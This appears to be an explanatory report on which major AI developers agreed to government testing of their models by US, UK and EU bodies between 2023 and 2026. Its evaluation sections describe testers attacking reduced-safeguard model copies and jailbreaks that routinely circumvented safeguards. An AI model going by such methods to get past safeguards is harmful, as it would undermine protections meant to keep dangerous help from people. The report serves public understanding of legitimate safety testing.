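# Which major AI developers have joined government review of their models, and which have not

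## What government review of an AI model involves

In a government review of an AI model, a public body examines what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The review may happen before or after the model's release, and in the United States and Britain it depends mostly on the developer's consent. By June 2026, five American developers had signed agreements with the US government to allow such reviews: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Microsoft; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Meta, which owns Facebook, had not signed one. Quartz (2026), relaying a New York Times report based on unnamed sources, called it the only major American developer without such an agreement. Meta replied that it expected to reach one, effectively confirming that it had none.

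The five developers' main commitment, which Meta had not made, was to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, test their models before public release. The government's announcements contain no promise by the five to wait for CAISI's approval or to fix the problems it finds. The exact terms are unknown because officials have not published the agreements. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, cited "commercial sensitivities" for withholding them, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). In May 2026, officials did not say what they had changed in the new agreements or which models CAISI had tested, according to Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*.

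### Promises, agreements and legal duties

News reports often confuse safety commitments, testing agreements and legal duties. Only some of these give a government access to a model, and only a legal duty can compel a developer to comply.

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise about how it will test, secure or release its models. Executives of six companies, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, made one on 29 September 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Signatories are to set up internal monitoring teams, commission outside assessments and create board committees to receive the audit reports, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). None of these measures gives government testers access to the companies' models.

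A testing agreement is a voluntary, signed document that provides for a government institute's access to a developer's models. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, says that under memoranda of August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were to give the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes these memoranda as not legally binding. A developer that stopped cooperating would not be breaking the law, though it would embarrass itself and annoy the government.

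A legal duty applies even if the developer does not agree to it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

American federal policy has so far kept review voluntary. President Trump created a second review scheme, alongside CAISI's agreements, on 2 June 2026 with an executive order (the June order), published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold, for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

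Two members of the House introduced a bill on 10 November 2026 that would make government review mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their models and information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model, and possibly 30 more. Developers generally could not release a model until they had carried out the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. The five firms that signed with CAISI are not bound by any such requirements.

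### The American and British institutes

CAISI has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute after an October 2023 executive order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its tasks under that name, including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a change that TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* calls linguistic. CAISI, the name on the May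 2026 agreements, is still the more familiar name.

The US center for AI safety is small for the job. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that it was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent director (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026, carried by ABC News).

That counterpart is Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Critics took the change from "Safety" to "Security" to mean that its purpose had narrowed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. The American centre was also renamed in 2025, but it changed less than the rhetoric around the renaming suggested. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI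 agree to let US government test AI models*, its core work of testing the most advanced models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks had stayed largely the same.

### How an evaluation proceeds

An evaluation begins when a developer gives the testers access, which can happen well before the model is finished. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an account of a year's work with both institutes, describes access at several stages of development. The testers also received design documents for the safeguards, lists of weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, and the detailed rules on which requests the model should refuse. Anthropic reasoned that testers with this material could go straight to the likely weak points.

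The developer may then supply a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model with its refusals weakened or removed. The ordinary version is a poor guide to capability because a refusal to answer a question about a pathogen doesn't show whether the model could answer it. Anthropic supplied copies ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected copy and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. They could therefore measure both the model's capabilities and the effort needed to get past its protections. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" provide reduced-safeguard versions, so presumably not every time.

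The testing concentrates on whether the model could help someone break into computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons. A common measure is "uplift", roughly the difference between what a person can do with the model and without it. The methods are not settled. NIST asked for public comment on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as late as 24 November 2026.

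The agreements of May 2026 allow some of this work to take place in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of the US government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. One likely reason for the secrecy is that judging whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct can require knowledge that the government does not publish. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

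Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer, which decides what to do. In the 2025 tests, the government teams found several kinds of weakness in the filters Anthropic used to catch attempts to get around its models' refusals. The company patched some of them. In one case it redesigned the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack and left the underlying weakness in place. NIST also said that CAISI's joint work with UK AISI led to concrete security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic. These accounts come from the participants, who all have reasons to present the cooperation as a success, but Anthropic's is specific enough to be persuasive evidence that testing changed the product.

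Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can forbid a release, so a developer could also have read the findings and released the model unchanged. CAISI's agreements are meant to produce "voluntary product improvements", and Congress has not given the centre a permanent legal basis. UK AISI describes its purpose as informing governments about risks and helping developers strengthen their security.

Other parts of the US government have gone further than the institutes can. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It lists that step among the administration's "other approaches", separate from the voluntary review in the June order. Developers can therefore face compulsory measures whether or not they take part in voluntary testing.

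### Open-weight models

The timing of a review matters most for open-weight models, because once the developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, modify and share them. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on computers they control and give customers remote access to the models.

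Testing a closed model is still useful after its release. Government testers kept finding weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards after release, and Anthropic could fix them because every customer was using the company's own copy. Anthropic could also limit who had access. Live in the Future, a commentary site, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that only about 50 organisations could use at first, under signed terms. The site argues that CAISI's way of working relies on this control over distribution, and that developers lose it when they release open models such as Meta's Llama.

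Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot recall the weights, and a user with some skill can strip out the refusals. The public then has access to roughly the same capabilities as the reduced-safeguard version. This seems to be a reason to test open-weight models earlier rather than a reason not to test them, because the weeks before release are the last point at which a government finding could lead the developer to hold something back.

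### Five degrees of participation

"Joined" can describe quite different things, and it helps to separate five degrees:

1. A public promise. The developer has made a safety commitment, as Meta did when it signed the accord in September 2026.
2. A signed agreement. The developer has a testing agreement with an institute. Microsoft announced agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.
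3. A model handed over before release. OpenAI confirmed that it had given the US government GPT-5.5 for national security testing before the public launch, Mediafax reported.
4. Findings acted on. Anthropic changed its safeguards after the tests it described in September 2025.
5. Findings published. The institute or the developer tells the public what the testers found, often in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks.

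The later degrees on the list are harder to observe. Companies and governments announce agreements, but a handover usually becomes public only if the developer mentions it. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but there is no public list of those models, so outsiders cannot tell how many evaluations involved each of the five firms. Publication is the weakest point. The Congressional Research Service observed that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, and the Associated Press found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether by November 2026.

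A firm does not have to move through the degrees in order, or stay at the one it has reached. In 2025 Anthropic had a high degree of involvement with UK AISI, having handed over models early and rebuilt safeguards in response to what the testers found. In September 2026 it declined to let the same institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Neither side said that the relationship was over, so Anthropic was still a partner of the institute but had not reached the third degree for that model.

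### Who counts as a major developer

On 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Tom's Hardware wrote that "every major U.S. frontier AI lab" now took part in government testing before release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* likewise counted five major laboratories. On 24 June, The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* called Meta the last holdout, though Meta had not withdrawn from anything in the meantime. The May reports had in effect counted only firms with agreements as major, so participation was complete by definition, and the June reports added Meta as a sixth major firm.

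Other lists from the same year also differ. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that came to the White House on 4 August to look at draft rules for the June order's review included Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, the chipmaker Nvidia and some smaller firms. Nvidia also signed the accord in September, although it was not one of the five companies with testing agreements in June. Microsoft was one of those five, and its chief executive attended the White House lunch on the day of the accord, but he is not among the reported signatories.

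A developer can be "major" because of its size, its importance in the industry or the strength of its best model, and a single release can change its standing on the last of these. The June order avoids this problem in principle by classifying models instead of companies, but the test is secret. The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch mistakes. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology could fall outside it. Without a public list of covered models, outsiders can count the developers that have announced agreements but cannot tell what share of the relevant models those agreements cover.

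## 2023 and 2024: public pledges and the first testing agreements

Britain's government was the first to get leading AI developers to promise early access to their models. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street and persuaded all three to let British officials test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Meta was not at the meeting. The next month Sunak announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", though nobody had yet worked out what access would mean in practice.

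Officials first asked for the models' weights, which would have let them study a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others. The British dropped the request once it was clear that their tests would work through a chat interface. But this meant the models would stay on the companies' computers, where employees could watch the tests, and some researchers worried that a company might use what it saw to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests, and the testers agreed to enter no classified information. The testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, on the reasoning that a model able to plan advanced experiments with one could also plan them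 with the other.

### The White House, Bletchley and Seoul pledges

The public pledges that followed involved more companies but were less specific about government access. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September and Apple in July 2024, but xAI never signed.

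The first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it could do. The text describes the outside testers as "independent domain experts" and does not require them to work for a government. The second commitment was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". A company could keep both promises without giving a government a model to test. The Associated Press pointed out on the day of the announcement, in a report PBS carried as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that some commitments called for third-party oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

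The July pledges also covered few models. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under a literal reading, a company still catching up with its rivals had not promised to test its next model. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the wording for the September signatories covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which would include most new flagships.

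Governments took on a stated role in testing at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain. On 2 November 2023, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten companies and company divisions there, including Meta and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), everyone present "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Governments accepted an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their own countries. The tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". No company committed to handing over a particular model or to a date for doing so.

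Sunak described the outcome in stronger terms than the statement did. In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he called it a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would work together to test models before and after release. The press release would have led readers to expect the companies to start handing over models, while the statement supports a weaker expectation. This difference led to an argument within six months.

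Sixteen companies signed the last of the three pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The signatories again included Meta and xAI, along with companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they had set in advance. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

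The Seoul text qualified its commitments on government testing. Risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", including evaluations by a company's home government. Companies also had to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" helped to assess their models, so a company could satisfy that clause by reporting that no government had tested them. Where details were too sensitive to publish, signatories were to share them with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. For Meta, OpenAI and the other American firms, that meant the US government, so the pledge gave Britain no particular claim on their models.

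### The British access dispute of 2024

A month before the Seoul summit, Politico reported that most developers had not given UK AISI the access it expected. According to a summary of the story in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter described as the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute time to test it.

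Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that, as an American company, Meta should have to comply only with American regulations. Others at the companies said that testing might leak trade secrets or delay releases. Computer Weekly reports in *AI Seoul Summit* that it asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough given these problems. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and did not address the lack of access.

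The Bletchley statement partly supported Meta's answer, because it gave each government responsibility for models developed in its own country. But under the statement, governments were also expected to work together on testing, and by the spring of 2024 Britain and the United States had agreed to do so. Meta had no American test to cite in place of the British one, because the US institute did not sign its first agreements with developers until August.

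It is harder to say whether the three companies broke a promise. Computer Weekly wrote that four developers had "agreed" at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* described the same access as "requested". Readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter asked where the commitment was written down. One doubted that it existed. Another thought the companies had probably made an unwritten agreement, partly because they had not denied it, but could find no specific published promise that they had violated.

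TIME's later account of the Downing Street meeting strengthens the case against OpenAI and Anthropic, because in it their chief executives personally agree to access before release. The case against Meta is weaker. It rests on a general statement and on what Sunak said about it, although according to a press report quoted in the newsletter discussion, he named Meta among the companies that would "deepen" the access they gave Britain.

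In May 2024 UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced results from tests the institute had run in April on models that were already public. TIME reported that by January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Within the year, then, two of the three companies Politico had criticised were cooperating with pre-release testing. There is no public record of a comparable test of a Meta model in this period.

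But that record is thin. The Gemini Ultra test became public only because three people told TIME about it. Two of them said it had found no significant new risks. The government is still reluctant to say more. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a written question to ministers asking whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release. The minister replied that the government did not give a running commentary on the models being tested.

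### The August 2024 agreements

The United States obtained its first written promises of access on 29 August 2024, when CAISI announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had made all three public pledges, but so had several companies that did not sign one.

| Developer | White House pledges | Bletchley statement | Seoul commitments | CAISI agreement by end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
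| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the summer of 2024, Meta's position was ordinary. Like Meta, Google and Microsoft had no agreement with CAISI, and xAI had signed fewer pledges than Meta.

NIST published only an outline of the two agreements. They provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. CAISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with UK AISI. NIST presented the agreements as building on the White House pledges. Unlike the pledges, the agreements named a government body that would receive the models.

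NIST did not say how long before a release the testers would get a model, which models counted as "major", or whether the companies would supply versions with reduced safeguards. The memoranda stayed private, and CAISI renegotiated them in 2026.

### The first joint evaluations

CAISI, then called US AISI, and UK AISI first tested a model together in the autumn of 2024. The model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. The institutes published an overview, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Although the testing was called joint, the two teams ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), and gave Anthropic their findings before the release.

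The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. The safeguard tests measured how easily a user could "jailbreak" the model by wording a request so that the model answers something it should refuse. CAISI developed an automated grader for these tests, using a second language model to grade Claude's responses. This lets testers score far more responses than people could read, but the results depend partly on how accurately the second model grades them.

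According to TIME, Claude did better than any model the institutes had previously tested at software engineering tasks of a kind that might speed up AI research, but jailbreaks "routinely circumvented" its safeguards. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, expressed alarm at the combination of these jailbreaks and Claude's strong performance in biology when it had specialised research software. A model that knows a lot of biology is a greater worry if its refusals are easy to get around, though strong results on research tasks do not show that it could help someone make a weapon.

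The institutes published these results on 19 November, four weeks after customers had begun using the model, so only Anthropic, and not the public, could react to them before the release. For biology, the institutes published only the American institute's results.

The second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December. The report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, hacking, and software and AI development. It does not cover safeguards, so it is a narrower check than the one on Claude. Each institute again ran its own tests, and they worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings. They shared initial findings with OpenAI before the release. They tested "a version of" o1, so the results may not apply exactly to the product that customers received.

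Neither evaluation could show that a model was safe. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and that with the access the institute then had, some of the experiments needed for more confidence could be run only inside the companies. A worrying result from this kind of test is therefore more informative than a reassuring one. UK AISI also often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

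### The reporting duty in Biden's executive order

All this testing was voluntary, but developers had one compulsory duty to the US government. On 30 October 2023, three days before the Bletchley statement, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on the most powerful models they were training or planned to train. They had to describe the training, explain how they were protecting the weights, and hand over the results of their red-team tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

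The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report those too. A computing threshold is practical because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet say what the model will be able to do. But computing is only a rough guide to danger, and a smaller model with a dangerous skill would escape the duty.

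The order entitled officials to the results of a company's own tests but, unlike the voluntary agreements, did not provide for officials to test the model themselves.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. He did not undo the White House pledges, which the companies had intended to keep until regulation covered the same issues. But the government had never set up a way to check whether the companies were keeping their pledges.

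### Whether the companies kept their pledges

The most thorough check of the White House pledges so far is an academic paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers, based on what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed in 363 of 480 cases, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

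The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges fitted the first group's existing business better.

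The scores on government access are much lower than these totals suggest. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with a government, because of their August 2024 agreements with CAISI. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues rejected that claim because they were looking for more than public disclosure. They did credit Meta with internal and external red-teaming, although not with covering all the risks listed in the pledge. Microsoft, which finished above Meta overall, got no credit for external red-teaming.

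These figures measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Google, for example, received no credit for sharing information with governments, although UK AISI had tested Gemini Ultra before launch. TIME revealed that test only in January 2025, after the study's cut-off, and the researchers did not count press reports anyway. A low score may therefore reflect secrecy. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed any company's behaviour, because a company got the same credit for things it would have done without them.

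The overall average also overstates some companies' performance. The highest-scoring commitment, at 92%, was to mark AI-generated images and audio, but half of the 16 companies met it automatically because they made no models that generate either.

The study also gives two different average scores for protecting model weights, 17% in the abstract and introduction and 22.9% in the results section. The difference is due to Palantir, which the introduction lists among the companies scoring zero but the detailed table gives full marks. Weight protection is among the weakest areas on either figure, and the error does not affect the findings on government access, but the exact percentages deserve some caution.

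Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check in one respect, because each signatory had promised to publish a document by February 2025, the month of the French summit. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies had signed by then: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and China's MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the total to 20. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has tracked which companies published. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025, including Meta and xAI. An earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories that had published nothing.

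Companies may not follow the frameworks they publish. Google DeepMind had published one, and in the spring of 2024 it was the only one of the four developers to give Britain access before release. In September 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported concern among civil society groups that DeepMind was failing to meet its 2024 commitments because of a new way it was releasing models.

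## 2025: a European code that Meta refused, and a new mandate for the American institute

The complaint against Google DeepMind concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released to subscribers and developers on 25 March 2025 and to free users within days. Google published no model card (its name for a system card) at launch, although it had promised in the White House pledge of July 2023 to publish safety reports on significant new models. In April, Google said it considered the release experimental, had already tested the model internally, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, and added more detail later that month.

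In late August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted the company to count a model as deployed from the day the public could use it, and to say which governments and outside testers had examined each model and when. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5. According to TIME, UK AISI received the model only after Google released it in March.

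Google probably broke no written promise on outside tests, because the Seoul text calls for them only "as appropriate". The late report is harder to excuse, because people used the model for three weeks before Google published anything about its safety tests, and calling a model experimental does not change its risks. But the White House pledge set no deadline, so the critics could show only that Google had been slow.

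xAI faced a similar complaint after it released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, both competitors, publicly called this irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at the time. It published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. That is also the date of its risk management framework in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of an advocacy group's comparison of AI developers.

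xAI had never signed the White House pledge, so it had not made Google's promise to report on each significant model. It had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It put out a draft that month and took until August to finish it. The complaint about Grok 4's missing card therefore rested mostly on what other developers usually did, while the complaint about the framework rested on xAI's own promise. In both companies' cases, critics could do little except embarrass them. The European Union was by then turning some of the same practices into legal duties.

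### How the AI Act and the code fit together

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of tasks. Under Article 53, all providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their models' training data.

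Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The Act's exemptions for some open-source models do not cover this group, so a developer that publishes its model's weights must still comply with Article 55.

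The threshold may soon cover too many models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test.

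The code, published on 10 July 2025, turns these general duties into detailed measures. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but it can use other methods to show that it complies, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

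The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, could still find a signatory in breach. The Commission claims only that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Lawyers sometimes overstate the benefit of signing. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a French law firm's guide to the code, describes it as a "presumption of compliance".

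The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. That extension covers Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 that, by Meta's published figure, was trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute. Any new Meta model above the threshold would have to comply as soon as the company offered it in Europe.

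### What the safety chapter demands

The code goes further on outside testing than the White House and Seoul pledges did. Before releasing a model, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess it for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer can go without outside evaluators only if the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be acceptable, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Developers must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and a version with reduced safeguards.

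The second exception could be large. Few organisations can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, and a developer that started looking late might honestly report that nobody suitable was free. A strict reading of "reasonable efforts" would prevent this, but the Commission would have to insist on it.

Measure 3.5 of the chapter requires outside scrutiny to continue after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must also share the model's chains of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out before answering, where these exist. The exception for comparably safe models applies here too.

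Some of the conditions protect the evaluators. A developer may not train its models on their tests without permission, or retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules on security and disclosure. It normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These limits partly address the worry UK AISI's early testers had about companies watching their work.

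An open-weight developer could meet some of these demands easily. Samwald and colleagues list downloadable weights as one acceptable way to give evaluators access. Meta would not have had to build a special system for outsiders to test a Llama model after release, though it would still have needed evaluators before release.

The evaluators do not have to work for a government. The government's part comes through reports to the AI Office, the section of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A signatory must give the office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. It must also write a Model Report before it puts the model on the market, containing:

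- a detailed justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail
- the results of relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- a description of the access given to outside evaluators, and any available reports from them
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision

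The random samples are a sensible check, because officials can read the answers themselves and spot some problems that a score can hide, such as a badly designed test or a question the model misunderstood. They can also ask for more samples.

Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must then provide updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

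Under the chapter, a developer must not release a model unless the developer itself has determined, using criteria from its own framework, that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office receives the developer's reasons, but the chapter gives it no vote on the release. European officials may therefore learn more than CAISI does about how a company reached its decision, without having tested the model themselves.

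### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list.

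Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025 in a LinkedIn post by Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer. He argued that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He also said it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them. In support, he cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to pause the Act's implementation.

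Kaplan did not say which measures went too far, so his strongest claim is difficult to check. The section on outside testing gives it some support. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but does not require outside evaluators, and recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing". The safety chapter makes outside evaluation the default and adds details that are not in the article, such as the 30-day limit on delaying publication.

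However, the code supplies detail that the Act leaves out, and signing it is voluntary. A company that disliked the outside-evaluation measure could propose a different way to meet Article 55. Kaplan's argument is therefore a better reason for declining the code than for opposing the Act. The other large developers seem to have weighed the drawbacks differently. Google, for instance, signed even though it said that the Act and the code risked slowing AI in Europe.

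The Commission replied that Meta still had to comply with the law. According to UGGC Avocats, the Commission had already announced that companies outside the code would face stricter controls. The reason, according to its July 2025 guidelines, is that the AI Office knows less about how these companies comply and may need to ask them more questions.

xAI explained its partial signature in a post on X on 31 July. The company said it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter. It described other parts of the Act and the code as harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions as overreach. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. For the purposes of reviewing dangerous models, though, it accepted the same chapter as OpenAI and Anthropic, three weeks after releasing Grok 4 without a system card.

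### European enforcement from August 2026

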